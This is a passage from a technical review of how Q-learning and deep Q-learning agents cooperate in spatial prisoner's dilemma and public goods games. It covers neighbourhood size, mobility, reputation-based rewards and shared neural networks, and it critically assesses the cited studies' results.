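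The other reason is that cooperation can actually raise an agent's payoff if partners respond to it. Geng and colleagues also studied pairs that meet repeatedly and remember what both players did in the previous round. For these pairs, win-stay, lose-shift is a stable outcome if γ is greater than the dilemma strength r = c/(B − c), so a harder dilemma requires agents that value the future more. Zheng and colleagues describe similar results from a 2023 study by Ding and others, in which pairs of Q-learners played with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. Cooperation was high when the learners retained past experience (low α) and valued the future (high γ). It was lower when they retained experience but gave little weight to the future, and defection took over when they gave little weight to experience.

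Q-learners can therefore cooperate outside the weak game too. The weak game makes cooperation easier for agents that know only their own last action, because an agent surrounded by defectors gets the same payoff whether it cooperates or defects. Measuring the size of this effect would require varying P − S while keeping T − R, the state and the learning parameters fixed. Weng and Lee's payoff scale allows this, but each lattice study in this section keeps S at a single value.

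### Cooperation against temptation

Mangold and colleagues measured how the cooperation level of plain Q-learners depends on b. They used the weak game on a wrapped grid of 100 by 100 cells, with up to four neighbours per agent and no self-interaction. Agents started as cooperators or defectors at random, with all Q-values at zero, and acted one at a time. The learning parameters were α = 0.75, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. Each run lasted 20,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 2,000 rounds of each of ten runs.

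In their simulations, cooperation survived at every temptation between 1 and 2, whether the lattice was full or partly empty, whereas under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 cooperators die out once temptation passes 1.038. Cooperation on a full lattice was low, however, which agreed with earlier work using the same algorithm. Fan, Song and colleagues also note in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation* that in most studies Q-learning alone fails to solve the problem of cooperation in well-mixed populations or on networks where everyone has the same number of partners.

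The worked updates suggest that cooperation survives because defection loses its value among defectors. Where defectors have only defecting neighbours, their Q-values for defection decay until they are no higher than those for cooperation, and some of them switch. Each defector next to a new cooperator then receives b, which restores its Q-value for defection. The lattice therefore settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Mangold and colleagues give a less exact explanation, that players learn that nobody earns anything if everyone defects. The agents can't learn this directly, since they don't observe what others do.

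Raising b strengthens the second half of this cycle but not the first, because a defector without cooperating neighbours earns 0 at any b. This is consistent with cooperation staying above zero as temptation rises. It also implies that the result may not hold in games with S below P, where a defector surrounded by defectors has a reason to keep defecting. Exploration would still keep cooperation at 1% or more in such games.

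### Empty cells and movement

Cooperation rose steadily as Mangold and colleagues removed agents from the lattice. With only 10% of the cells occupied, it hardly depended on temptation.

Most of this cooperation comes from agents with no neighbours. At 10% occupancy, an agent has no neighbours with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Such an agent earns nothing whatever it does, so its Q-values stay at zero and it picks its actions at random. About half of these isolated agents count as cooperators at any time, which alone produces a cooperation level of about 33%. At 50% occupancy, only about 6% of agents are isolated, so they contribute about three percentage points. The rest of any increase at that density must come from agents that have fewer neighbours, but still some.

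In a second experiment, at b = 1.4, agents could also try to move to a random empty cell next to them. Each attempt succeeded with a fixed probability, called the mobility rate, and an agent that failed to move lost its turn. Movement made little difference to cooperation, which stayed within a narrow range. Cooperation was lowest on almost full lattices, and at other densities it was lowest when moves rarely succeeded. Mangold and colleagues suggest that cooperators that try to move and fail are easy targets for neighboring defectors, whose high payoffs then reinforce defection.

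### Copying as something to learn

Mangold and colleagues then replaced the actions "cooperate" and "defect" with "copy the best", which means adopting the current behaviour of the highest-scoring neighbour. Agents learned whether to copy or move. The temptation was again 1.4, but these runs lasted up to 100,000 rounds and had a much higher exploration rate of 0.15.

When agents knew more about their neighbours, cooperation disappeared at almost every combination of density and mobility. The main exception was a peak at low mobility when about 59% of the cells were occupied, just enough for randomly placed agents to form a connected cluster across the grid. There, agents that chose to copy tended to belong to clusters of cooperators, while those that chose to move were mostly defectors. With low mobility, the clusters survived these roaming defectors. When every attempt to move succeeded,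 defectors easily reached the clusters and scored well there, so nearby cooperators copied them. In one comparison starting from stripes of cooperators and defectors, defection spread within about a hundred rounds when agents moved freely, but clusters of slow-moving cooperators were still there after 100,000 rounds.

Adding a third action, "persist", in which an agent keeps both its behaviour and its position, made cooperation more common. Cooperation survived even just below the 59% density, where defectors had previously taken over at most mobility rates. The surviving clusters contained both copying and persisting agents. The persisting agents surrounded the copying ones and shielded them from successful defectors they might have copied. The persisting agents also earned more inside the cluster than they would have alone or next to defectors. Mangold and colleagues call this relationship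 symbiotic.

In the first experiments, exploration kept producing new cooperators because agents chose randomly between cooperating and defecting. Here they choose randomly between copying, persisting and moving, which can't bring cooperation back once it has disappeared, just as pure copying can't. This is why cooperation could reach zero here at a temptation where it survived among agents with no knowledge of their surroundings. For the same reason, the cooperation that did survive here can't be a by-product of exploration.

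### Local play, local learning and payoff information

Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Shi and Zhou, *Spatial reciprocity under reinforcement learning mechanism*, which found that spatial structure supports cooperation among reinforcement learners only if the local neighbours they play overlap with those they learn from.

In copying models, a difference between the two neighbourhoods can help cooperation. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) reports such a case, as its title indicates. In *Impact of neighborhood separation on the spatial reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma*, Xia, Miao and Zhang (2013) kept one neighbourhood fixed and varied the size of the other, and found that cooperation did best at a medium size. These findings need not conflict with the result for learners, because two neighbourhoods of different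 sizes still overlap if both are centred on the same agent.

More information about neighbours can also increase cooperation among Q-learners without producing clusters. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues let agents take their neighbours' payoffs into account, and cooperation increased significantly. When this information had a suitable weight, cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern. On a perfect chessboard with four neighbours per agent, half of the agents cooperate, but each cooperator meets only defectors and never receives R, so the cooperation level alone would be misleading.

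Random noise in the payoffs can also affect cooperation, depending on the type of noise. Zheng and colleagues report a 2022 study in which Lévy noise, which includes occasional very large shocks, raised cooperation by giving cooperative actions higher Q-values. Gaussian noise, in which very large shocks are extremely rare, produced no such advantage.

### The number of neighbours

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested how much information Q-learners need in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. In their model the state is the number of cooperating neighbours, so an agent with k neighbours has k + 1 states and 2(k + 1) Q-values. They varied k from 1 to 12 on a wrapped 50 by 50 grid. Each agent's neighbourhood included the four nearest cells first, then the four diagonal ones, then those further out.

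The payoffs were T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1, giving a dilemma strength of 0.1. Each agent received the mean payoff from its neighbours. All agents acted simultaneously and learned with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. Each run lasted two million rounds, and the results are averages over the last 10,000 rounds of 50 runs.

Cooperation rose with the number of neighbours, k, peaked at k = 3 and then declined. The table shows how long agents kept to one action and how often they switched.

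| Neighbours | Mean spell of cooperation | Mean spell of defection | Share of rounds with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | Very long | About 0.02 |
| 2 | About 8 rounds | About 20 rounds | About 0.089 |
| 3 | About 6 rounds | About 15 rounds | Higher than with 2 |
| 12 | About 1 round | Much longer than cooperation | About 0.14 |

With one neighbour, agents defected persistently, and Ku and colleagues attribute all their cooperation to exploration. With twelve neighbours, agents switched far more often than exploration could explain, but never cooperated for more than about one round at a time. A switching rate of 0.14 and spells of one round imply that they cooperated in roughly 7% of rounds, well above the floor of 0.5%.

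Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having too little information and having too many states. Agents with few neighbours can't detect chances for mutual cooperation, while agents with many neighbours visit some states too rarely to learn what works there. The effect of the learning rate supports the second part of this explanation. A higher α, which speeds up learning, increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods but reduced it in small ones. The spell lengths alone don't explain why three neighbours are better than two, since by those lengths agents would spend a little under 30% of their time cooperating in both cases.

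A larger k gives each agent more partners in the game as well as more states, so the experiment did not vary information alone. It may also change whether play is mutual, because each agent draws its own neighbours. If the draws are independent, an agent with one neighbour has a one-in-four chance that this neighbour also draws it. Most agents would then have no influence on the payoffs of the agent that determines theirs, and cooperation could not be rewarded in return. With four neighbours, play is always mutual. The increase in mutual play could explain some of the rise from one neighbour to three, but not the decline after that.

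Geng and colleagues found another advantage of having few partners, this time in a public goods game whose multiplier falls when agents defect. Learners on sparser networks reached cooperation sooner. They updated their values from fewer interactions at a time, so chance fluctuations were larger and helped them escape defection.

In Ku and colleagues' simulations, the discount factor γ mattered more than the learning rate. Lowering γ reduced cooperation, which became negligible at γ = 0.7 or below for every neighbourhood size. With two players, win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ > r, which would require only γ > 0.1 in this game. But players in the two-player case remember what both of them did, whereas an agent on this lattice sees only how many neighbours cooperated, and each neighbour is also responding to others.

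The same peak appeared on scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many partners, although the best number there was four. The hubs hardly cooperated, whereas in copying models they are usually the most reliable cooperators, because their many partners give them high scores and others copy them.

### Clusters and mixtures

At a cooperation level of 30%, cooperators can form compact clusters, a chessboard pattern or an unstructured mixture in which agents keep switching between cooperation and defection. Measuring how often cooperators' neighbours also cooperate distinguishes these cases. The rate is 30% in an unstructured mixture, higher in clusters and lower in a chessboard pattern. A second test is to switch off exploration after training, which should eliminate cooperation that depends on random choices.

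By these criteria, most cooperation among plain Q-learners looks like a mixture. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial patterns and concluded that cooperation did not require them. They also built a theory that leaves out agents' locations. It reproduced the rise and fall of cooperation with k but was least accurate for two to four neighbours, where neighbouring agents' actions were correlated. The theory is not a fully independent check because it takes the agents' preferences for cooperation from the lattice simulations, so it already includes any effect of the lattice on what agents learn.

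This mixture is partly systematic. Ku and colleagues found that agents were more likely to prefer cooperation when a larger share of their neighbours cooperated. Bush–Mosteller learners showed the same conditional cooperation. With three or four neighbours, the average Q-value still favoured defection in every state, and cooperation came from a minority of agents whose Q-tables favoured it.

*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) reports that Q-learners in public goods games also do not rely on clusters of cooperators to resist defectors, and that they can start to cooperate even from full defection. *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double QQ-learning protocol* (2025) adds reputation and a version of Q-learning that avoids overestimating values. It also reports higher cooperation without large clusters, and some agents never stop switching.

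Among these studies, clusters are clearest in Mangold and colleagues' model, where agents choose between copying and persisting. Cooperation spreads by imitation, as in the original model, and reinforcement learning only determines when agents imitate. Q-learning can thus maintain cooperation without clusters, and can also maintain clusters when agents have the option to copy.

### Learning where to move

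Clusters can also form because agents learn where to go, even if none of them switches between cooperating and defecting. Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, using a public goods game on a ring of 64 patches instead of a prisoner's dilemma on a two-dimensional lattice. The ring held 448 permanent cooperators and 192 permanent defectors, and any number could share a patch. Cooperators produced a resource, which lowered their own payoff. The resource spread to neighbouring patches, and everyone consumed it. Crowding reduced everyone's payoff.

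Each agent used Q-learning to decide whether to stay, move left or move right. It could observe the resource level and the number of agents on its own patch, and how both compared with the two adjacent patches, which gave it 729 states. After training, Zhang and Zhao froze the Q-tables and kept exploration at 1%, its level late in training, so that the patterns they measured came from what agents had learned. Their clustering index is the variance of the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean. It is about 1 when cooperators are scattered at random, and higher when they gather in a few patches.

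| Who learns | Clustering of cooperators | Clustering of defectors | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 2,199 |
| Only defectors | 0.94 | 0.45 | 2,205 |
| Only cooperators | 24.7 | 0.97 | 1,759 |
| Both, at equal rates (0.05) | 7.9 | 1.46 | 1,977 |
| Both, cooperators four times faster (0.05 and 0.0125) | 22.6 | 3.21 | 1,599 |

These figures are averages over ten training runs per condition. Cooperators gathered around peaks in the resource because they had learned to move towards richer patches. The clusters remained when Zhang and Zhao replaced the learned tables with a simplified rule that kept this preference. When they removed the preference, the index fell to between 0.8 and 1.2, the level of random movement.

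When cooperators learned four times faster than defectors, the clusters turned into bands that travelled around the ring in all ten runs. The agents had come to prefer the same direction, although nothing in the environment distinguished left from right. The set of learning rates that produced travelling bands changed with further training, so the bands may not be permanent.

Clustering reduced total welfare to 20% below its level under random movement when only cooperators learned, and to 27% below it in the last row of the table. Clustering barely changed the total benefit from the resource but more than doubled the losses from crowding. Penalizing agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others recovered much of the lost welfare.

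Unlike clusters on the lattice, clusters on this ring bring little collective gain, because total production of the resource doesn't depend on where the cooperators are. Agents also can't change type, so a denser cluster never means more cooperators.

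## Rewards that include reputation

Most of the Q-learners described so far learn only from their own game payoffs, and on a full lattice they cooperate at low or moderate levels. In several recent models, the reward (the number an agent feeds into the Q-learning formula) also depends on reputation. In most of these models, reputation is a score that rises when an agent cooperates and falls when it defects. With reputation included in the reward, cooperation becomes far more common and sometimes nearly universal.

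Reputation can enter the learning process at different points. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the neighbours' reputation to set how much an agent's reward depends on their payoffs. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent's own reputation to its reward. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes the evolution of cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does the same and also uses reputation to set how often an agent explores. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents learn for themselves how to rate their neighbours.

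All four studies use a wrapped square lattice on which each agent has four neighbours.

| Study | Lattice | Game | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 by 100 | Dilemma strength r, up to 1 | Plain Q-learning, without reputation |
| Du and colleagues | Size not stated | Weak game, b between 1 and 2 | Reward from payoffs alone |
| Li and colleagues | 200 by 200 | Weak game, b between 1 and 2 | Fixed exploration rate |
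| Ren and colleagues | 400 agents | T up to 2, S down to −1 | Neural networks that learn from payoffs alone |

### A reward that counts the neighbours' payoffs

Zhao and colleagues set T = 1 + b, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −b, so their b is the dilemma strength r. An agent's state is the number of cooperators among itself and its four neighbours. Reputation lies between 0 and 1. All agents go through the same cycle together:

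1. Each agent chooses an action as in ordinary Q-learning, with an exploration rate of 1%.
2. It plays its neighbours and receives the mean payoff, π.
3. It takes its neighbours' mean reputation as a weight, w, and calculates its reward as (1 − w)π + wπₙ, where πₙ is the neighbours' mean payoff.
4. Its own reputation rises by a fixed step if it cooperated and falls by the same step if it defected.
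5. It updates its Q-table as usual, with this reward in place of its payoff.

An agent learns only from its own payoff when its neighbours have no reputation, and only from their payoffs when they all have full reputation.

Cooperating instead of defecting lowers an agent's own mean payoff by r, whatever its neighbours do. It also raises each neighbour's mean payoff by (1 + r)/4, because the neighbour gains 1 + r in one of its four games. The immediate reward therefore changes by

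−(1 − w)r + w(1 + r)/4,

which is positive when w is above 4r/(1 + 5r), a threshold that Zhao and colleagues derive. The table shows this change when some neighbours have full reputation and the others have none.

| Neighbours with full reputation | Change in reward from cooperating, r = 0.3 | Change in reward from cooperating, r = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
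| 3 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| 4 | +0.33 | +0.37 |

Two reputable neighbours are enough when r is below 1/3, and above that value an agent needs three. The rewards therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's move.

### An abrupt fall and a late recovery

Zhao and colleagues found that the lattice could reach full cooperation when r was 0.42 or less for every reputation step they tested, although exploration still makes agents defect about 0.5% of the time. Ku and colleagues' plain Q-learners, with the same learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate, cooperated in roughly 30% of rounds at best, at a dilemma strength of only 0.1.

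As r rises further, the outcome switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection. Near the switch, when r is about 0.45 to 0.47, the same settings can produce either result, depending on the random start. At r = 0.47, one run ended with about 80% cooperators and another with almost none, so an average over such runs would not describe either of them.

Under the Fermi rule, by contrast, cooperation falls to zero without a jump. The stag-hunt structure of the rewards may explain why reputation makes the change abrupt. Cooperators with cooperating neighbours keep each other's reputations high, which keeps cooperation rewarding. Once too few cooperators remain, reputations fall and the rewards revert to the ordinary game payoffs, so defection reinforces itself too.

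Zhao and colleagues' mathematical approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours instead of the whole lattice, also produces a jump near r = 0.45. In the approximation, the probability that an agent chooses the better action depends smoothly on the difference in reward, and a sensitivity parameter sets how strongly. The simulated agents have no such parameter, so the close match in the threshold may be partly due to the value chosen for it.

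Later rewards probably help explain why cooperation takes over at values of r between 1/3 and 0.42, where two reputable neighbours are no longer enough for immediate rewards to favour cooperating. In runs at r = 0.45 that ended in cooperation, agents on average preferred to cooperate when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood, counting themselves, were cooperating. At r = 0.42, cooperation appeared only when agents learned slowly and gave later rewards a large weight.

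Just below the threshold, agents try out both actions for about the first 10,000 rounds, and around half of them cooperate. Cooperation then drops sharply because defection brings higher rewards in the short term, and the lattice stays close to full defection for a long time. After roughly 100,000 rounds, cooperation starts to recover and eventually dominates.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the recovery to continued exploration and the gradual accumulation of reputation. But these runs used a reputation step of 0.5, so an agent can go from no reputation to full reputation in two rounds. The slow part must be forming a cluster of cooperators large enough to withstand the defectors around it. The paper's snapshots support this. In a successful run at r = 0.47, defectors had spread by 10 million rounds, but the surviving clusters then grew and merged until cooperators dominated the lattice at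 150 million. In an unsuccessful run with the same settings, the clusters had vanished by 100,000 rounds.

A simulation that stops after 100,000 rounds could therefore show defection where cooperation would eventually win. Cooperation can stay near zero for a long time before it rises, so checking that its level has stopped changing doesn't solve the problem. Du and colleagues stop their simulations at 100,000 rounds, as do Li and colleagues. The concern applies most to Du and colleagues, because some of their runs use nearly the same learning parameters as those of Zhao and colleagues, although the games differ.

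Even runs that collapse to full defection may later recover. Zhao and colleagues call full defection an absorbing state, one the lattice cannot leave, but their agents still try cooperation in about 0.5% of rounds. A large enough cluster of cooperators could form by chance, and a larger lattice would have more places for one to form. The range of r with two possible outcomes may therefore depend on lattice size and run length.

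### Adding an agent's own reputation

Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues reward agents directly for their own reputation, which runs from 0 to 100. With θ as the weight on reputation (Du and colleagues call it β), the reward is

(1 − θ) × payoff/(4b) + θ × reputation/100.

Dividing by 4b, the most an agent can earn in one round, puts both parts on the same scale. Li and colleagues multiply the whole expression by 4b, which doesn't change behaviour because all Q-values start at zero and scale by the same factor.

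Take an agent with four cooperating neighbours, the situation in which defection gains the most. If it always cooperates, its reputation eventually reaches 100 and its reward is (1 − θ)/b + θ. If it always defects, its reputation falls to zero and its reward is 1 − θ. Cooperating gives the higher reward when

θ > (b − 1)/(2b − 1).

This threshold is about 0.05 at b = 1.05 and 0.25 at b = 1.5, and it never exceeds 1/3 for b up to 2. Above the threshold, permanent cooperation gives a higher reward than permanent defection in every neighbourhood. Agents may still fail to learn this, because a single action changes their reputation by only a few points and their state doesn't include their reputation.

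In Du and colleagues' simulations, cooperation rose with θ at every temptation tested. Their snapshots at b = 1.05 show an unstable mixture of cooperators and defectors at θ = 0. At θ = 0.5, cooperators form larger clusters, but small, compact groups of defectors survive among them. At θ = 1, only scattered defectors remain. The clusters have more ragged borders than those in copying models. The result at θ = 1 is expected, since game payoffs no longer affect the reward, so temptation cannot matter.

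Reputation made little difference when agents learned extremely slowly or when the discount factor was close to 1. Du and colleagues suggest that very distant rewards then obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation. Cooperation was highest at intermediate learning rates and discount factors.

In Li and colleagues' model, agents update one at a time. At θ = 1, nearly all of them cooperated across the whole range of temptation, b. At intermediate θ, cooperation fell as b rose, then levelled off near 60%. At θ = 0.1 and b = 1.5, defectors dominated and cooperators survived mainly in small, compact clusters.

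The 60% plateau comes from a checkerboard-like pattern in which cooperators with high reputations alternate with defectors with low ones. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the rewards for a single round. At b = 1.5 and θ = 0.6, cooperating gives the higher immediate reward only if none of the neighbours cooperates. At θ = 0.9, it gives the higher immediate reward however many neighbours cooperate, and almost everyone cooperates. Because θ = 0.6 is far above the long-run threshold of 0.25, the checkerboard depends on agents giving too little weight to the long-term value of reputation.

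### Reputation and exploration

Li and colleagues also let reputation change the exploration rate. An agent explores more if its reputation is below its neighbours' average and less if it is above. With a baseline rate of 2% and the strongest version of the rule, an agent with a reputation of 0 whose neighbours all have 100 explores in about 39% of its turns. With the reputations reversed, it explores in about 0.1%.

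This rule raised cooperation above the level reached with a fixed exploration rate. So did a second change, which gave agents with low reputations more credit for cooperating and penalised those with high reputations more for defecting. The two together raised cooperation more than either did alone.

The exploration rule also produces cooperation by chance. Half of all exploratory actions are cooperative, so a disreputable defector among reputable cooperators cooperates in about 20% of its turns, while the cooperators almost never defect by chance. On a checkerboard with equal numbers of each, cooperation would then average about 60%. That matches the plateau, and Li and colleagues also attribute the excess over 50% partly to exploring defectors. However, the neighbour frequencies they report for θ = 0.6 imply a level closer to 50%, so exploration may not be the full explanation.

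### Agents that learn to rate their neighbours

In the models above, the programmer decides that cooperation improves an agent's reputation. Ren and colleagues leave this to the agents in a method called Learning with Reputation Reward, or LR2. Each agent has two small neural networks, one that chooses whether to cooperate and one that rates its neighbours. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives, and its reward is

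payoff × [β + (1 − β) × reputation].

Most of the results below use β = 0.6, which means an agent with full reputation keeps its whole payoff and one with no reputation keeps 60% of it.

An agent's rating network learns from the payoffs the agent receives after its neighbours have adjusted to their ratings, with a small penalty for disagreeing with other raters. The agent can therefore benefit from rating defectors poorly, because this gives its neighbours a reason to cooperate with it. By the end of training, defectors' reputations averaged below 0.1, while cooperators' averaged about 0.75 even at the highest temptation in that comparison.

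LR2 agents always cooperated at T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 (r = 0.1), and cooperated 98% of the time at T = 1.3 and S = −0.3 (r = 0.3). The baseline agents, which saw their neighbours' past actions but had no reputations, cooperated 0% of the time in both games. With S fixed at −0.33, LR2's cooperation fell from 82% at T = 1.30 to 15% at T = 1.37. Here, too, cooperation declined early in training and recovered once agents had learned to rate defectors poorly, but the decline and recovery took tens of thousands of rounds rather than millions.

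Ren and colleagues credit part of this success to clusters of cooperators, which grow in their snapshots. But clusters can't be necessary, because agents that met four randomly chosen opponents per round cooperated 98% of the time at T = 1.37, compared with 15% for agents with fixed neighbours on the lattice. The number of opponents mattered more, since cooperation collapsed both on the lattice and with random opponents when each agent faced eight.

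Learning the ratings also gave only a small advantage over the simplest fixed rule. Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with several rules from research on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have treated others well. Under image scoring, cooperating earns a good rating and defecting a bad one. Stern judging gives a good rating for cooperating with a well-rated agent or defecting against a badly rated one, and a bad rating otherwise. Simple standing is milder and rates all cooperation as good. The table gives cooperation levels with S = −0.33.

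| Rating rule | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ren and colleagues write that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed rules, but simple standing did better at the two highest temptations.

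The size of the reputation reward had a much larger effect. At T = 1.35, cooperation was 98% when an agent with no reputation kept half of its payoff, 33% when it kept 60%, and zero when it kept 70%. High cooperation under LR2 also requires nearly all agents to respond to reputation. At T = 1.30, replacing 10% of the agents with ones rewarded only by game payoffs reduced cooperation from 82% to 35%, and replacing 30% eliminated it.

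### Self-interest or a changed reward

The agents in all these models pursue their own rewards, but the modellers have changed those rewards in ways that favour cooperation. An agent rewarded only with its game payoffs would still face the same dilemma.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. In their model, an agent's own reputation never enters its reward. But an agent with reputable neighbours is rewarded for their gains, which it produces by cooperating. In their abstract they mention direct incentives as part of the explanation, and in their theory they treat reputation as a change to the reward. Concern for others is therefore built into the model, but cooperators still have to form clusters before that concern becomes strong enough to sustain them, and near the threshold they sometimes fail.

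Du and colleagues stress that they leave the payoff matrix and the network unchanged, and they compare their method to reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning. Some forms of shaping speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but a bonus for reputation can change it, as the threshold for θ shows. In Du and colleagues' model, and in Li and colleagues' model when θ is high, the designer has largely built cooperation into the reward.

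Ren and colleagues ran a better test of self-interest by setting β to 1, so that agents could see reputations but were rewarded only for game payoffs. Cooperation was 95% at r = 0.1, compared with zero for the baseline, but fell to zero at r = 0.3, where full LR2 reached 98%. Information about reputation can thus sustain cooperation among self-interested learners when temptation is low, but at the higher temptation cooperation depended on the changed reward. Li and colleagues found in a related test with θ = 0 that their exploration rule still raised cooperation, though partly by making defectors cooperate at random.

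*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) also leaves the rewards unchanged and uses reputation only as public information. In simulations without a lattice, 500 Q-learners met random partners and could see their own reputation and their partner's. Stern judging and simple standing led to cooperation once enough agents had learned to cooperate selectively, whereas image scoring led to mutual defection.

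This is the reverse of what Ren and colleagues found on the lattice for stern judging and image scoring. The role of reputation may explain the difference. If reputation is only information, agents need to be able to refuse to cooperate with a badly rated partner without damaging their own reputation, but under image scoring, refusing lowers their rating. If ratings also scale the reward, image scoring rewards agents for cooperating. The close match between image scoring and LR2 suggests that ratings did scale the reward in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

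## Neural-network learners

An agent with a Q-table learns the Q-values for each situation separately. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes a description of the situation and outputs a Q-value for each action. The same weights produce the Q-values for every situation, so learning from one situation also changes the estimates for others.

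The main advantage of a neural network over a table is that agents can use more information. If an agent's state is its own last action and those of its four neighbours, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible states, and a table needs only 64 entries, one for each state and action. If the state covers the same five agents over the last four rounds, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. An agent would never visit most of them, but a network can estimate their values from similar states.

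During training, the program stores experiences in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws random batches from it. For each experience, it compares the network's estimate with the payoff plus the discounted value of the next state, as in tabular Q-learning, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The modeller must also decide whether agents share a network. Agents with their own networks learn only from their own experience and can develop different policies. If all agents share one network, any two in the same state have the same Q-values. A change to the weights then affects the whole lattice at once, so behaviour doesn't have to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

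### One network for 900 agents

Weng and Lee used a shared network on their 30 by 30 lattice, with the 32-state representation described above. They raised the two dilemma strengths, Dg and Dr, together from 0.10 to 0.40. T therefore rose from 1.1 to 1.4 while S fell from −0.1 to −0.4, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of T and S.

The agents explored by choosing each action with a probability that depended on its Q-value. An agent cooperated with probability

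1 / (1 + exp[−(Q_C − Q_D)/τ]),

where τ is called the temperature. If cooperating has a Q-value 0.2 higher than defecting, an agent cooperates 88% of the time at τ = 0.1 but only 55% of the time at τ = 1. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 rounds of training. Weng and Lee measured exploration by B, the average temperature during the first half of that period. They then switched off learning, set τ to 0.1 and recorded cooperation for 5,000 rounds, averaging over 30 runs.

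Cooperation fell smoothly as either B or the dilemma strength rose. At low B it stayed high even when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. At a dilemma strength of 0.25, it was fairly high for B up to about 0.2 and then declined steadily. The decline was similar on 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 grids. All the tests used the same low temperature, so the differences in cooperation must come from what the network had learned, not from random choices during the test.

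### How exploration undermines cooperation

Weng and Lee trace the collapse to the shared network's internal representation of the game. Each agent's random choices disturb its neighbours, and all the resulting experiences go into one buffer. The network also can't distinguish between different situations that produce the same state. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training but only temporary noise among defectors later.

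They support this account with two measurements. As exploration increased, the states in which agents cooperated and those in which they defected became harder to tell apart in the network's hidden layer. The average gap between the Q-values of the two actions also shrank towards zero, although the Q-values remained stable. The first finding rests mainly on visual inspection, because the numerical score they report measures how well the hidden activity splits into any two groups, whether or not those groups match cooperation and defection.

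A simpler explanation would also fit. When neighbours act largely at random, an agent's choice hardly affects what they do next, so the network learns little beyond the immediate payoffs. With Dg = Dr, defecting always earns Dr more per game than cooperating. At the test temperature of 0.1, an agent that had learned only this difference would cooperate about 27% of the time at Dr = 0.10, 8% at Dr = 0.25 and 2% at Dr = 0.40. The difference is tiny compared with the Q-values, which can approach 100 at the discount factor of 0.99. But a difference of zero would produce 50% cooperation, so a vanishing difference can't by itself explain a collapse of cooperation.

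Limited capacity is unlikely to be the cause. The network has 96 hidden units and about 770 weights, which is more than enough to store 64 Q-values. With larger networks, cooperation rose when exploration was weak but still collapsed when exploration was strong.

Weng and Lee also tried two remedies. In the first, they divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the highest dilemma strength at which cooperation survived fell at first and then partly recovered, whereas with a single network it fell throughout. However, they counted cooperation as surviving above a level of 0.55 for the single network and only 0.15 for the groups, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Splitting the network made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but it also left each network with a tenth as many agents to learn from.

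The second remedy was to add information to the state. Adding the current temperature helped slightly at low exploration and hurt at high exploration. Adding a measure of training progress helped only in a narrow middle range. With both signals, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased. Weng and Lee conclude that the network had lacked information about the learning process. But the temperature falls steadily during training, so within a run it already indicates how far training has progressed. Combining the signals must therefore help partly because of how the network uses them.

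### The same agents on other networks

Weng and Lee repeated the experiment at a dilemma strength of 0.25 on three other networks, each with an average of four neighbours per agent. At every level of exploration, cooperation was almost the same on the lattice, a network divided into modules and a random network. It was low at every level on a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long-distance ones. Weng and Lee state in their abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, but their measurements show this only for the small-world network.

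Cooperation in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend on compact clusters. Under unconditional imitation, by contrast, cooperation at moderate temptation was much lower on a random graph than on the lattice.

Weng and Lee attribute the small-world result to rapid mixing through long-distance links. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result on the random network, where such links are at least as common. The number of neighbours may matter instead. The state has room for exactly four neighbours, and every agent on the other networks has four, but rewiring usually leaves some agents in a small-world network with more and others with fewer.

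### The value of later payoffs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *A reinforcement learning-based strategy updating model for the cooperative evolution* that temptation had little effect on deep Q-learners. Their agents use two sets of neural networks to predict their neighbours' behaviour and estimate future payoffs. Raising the discount factor, which gives later payoffs more weight, made clusters of cooperators larger. Zheng and colleagues report that the clusters grew until everyone cooperated.

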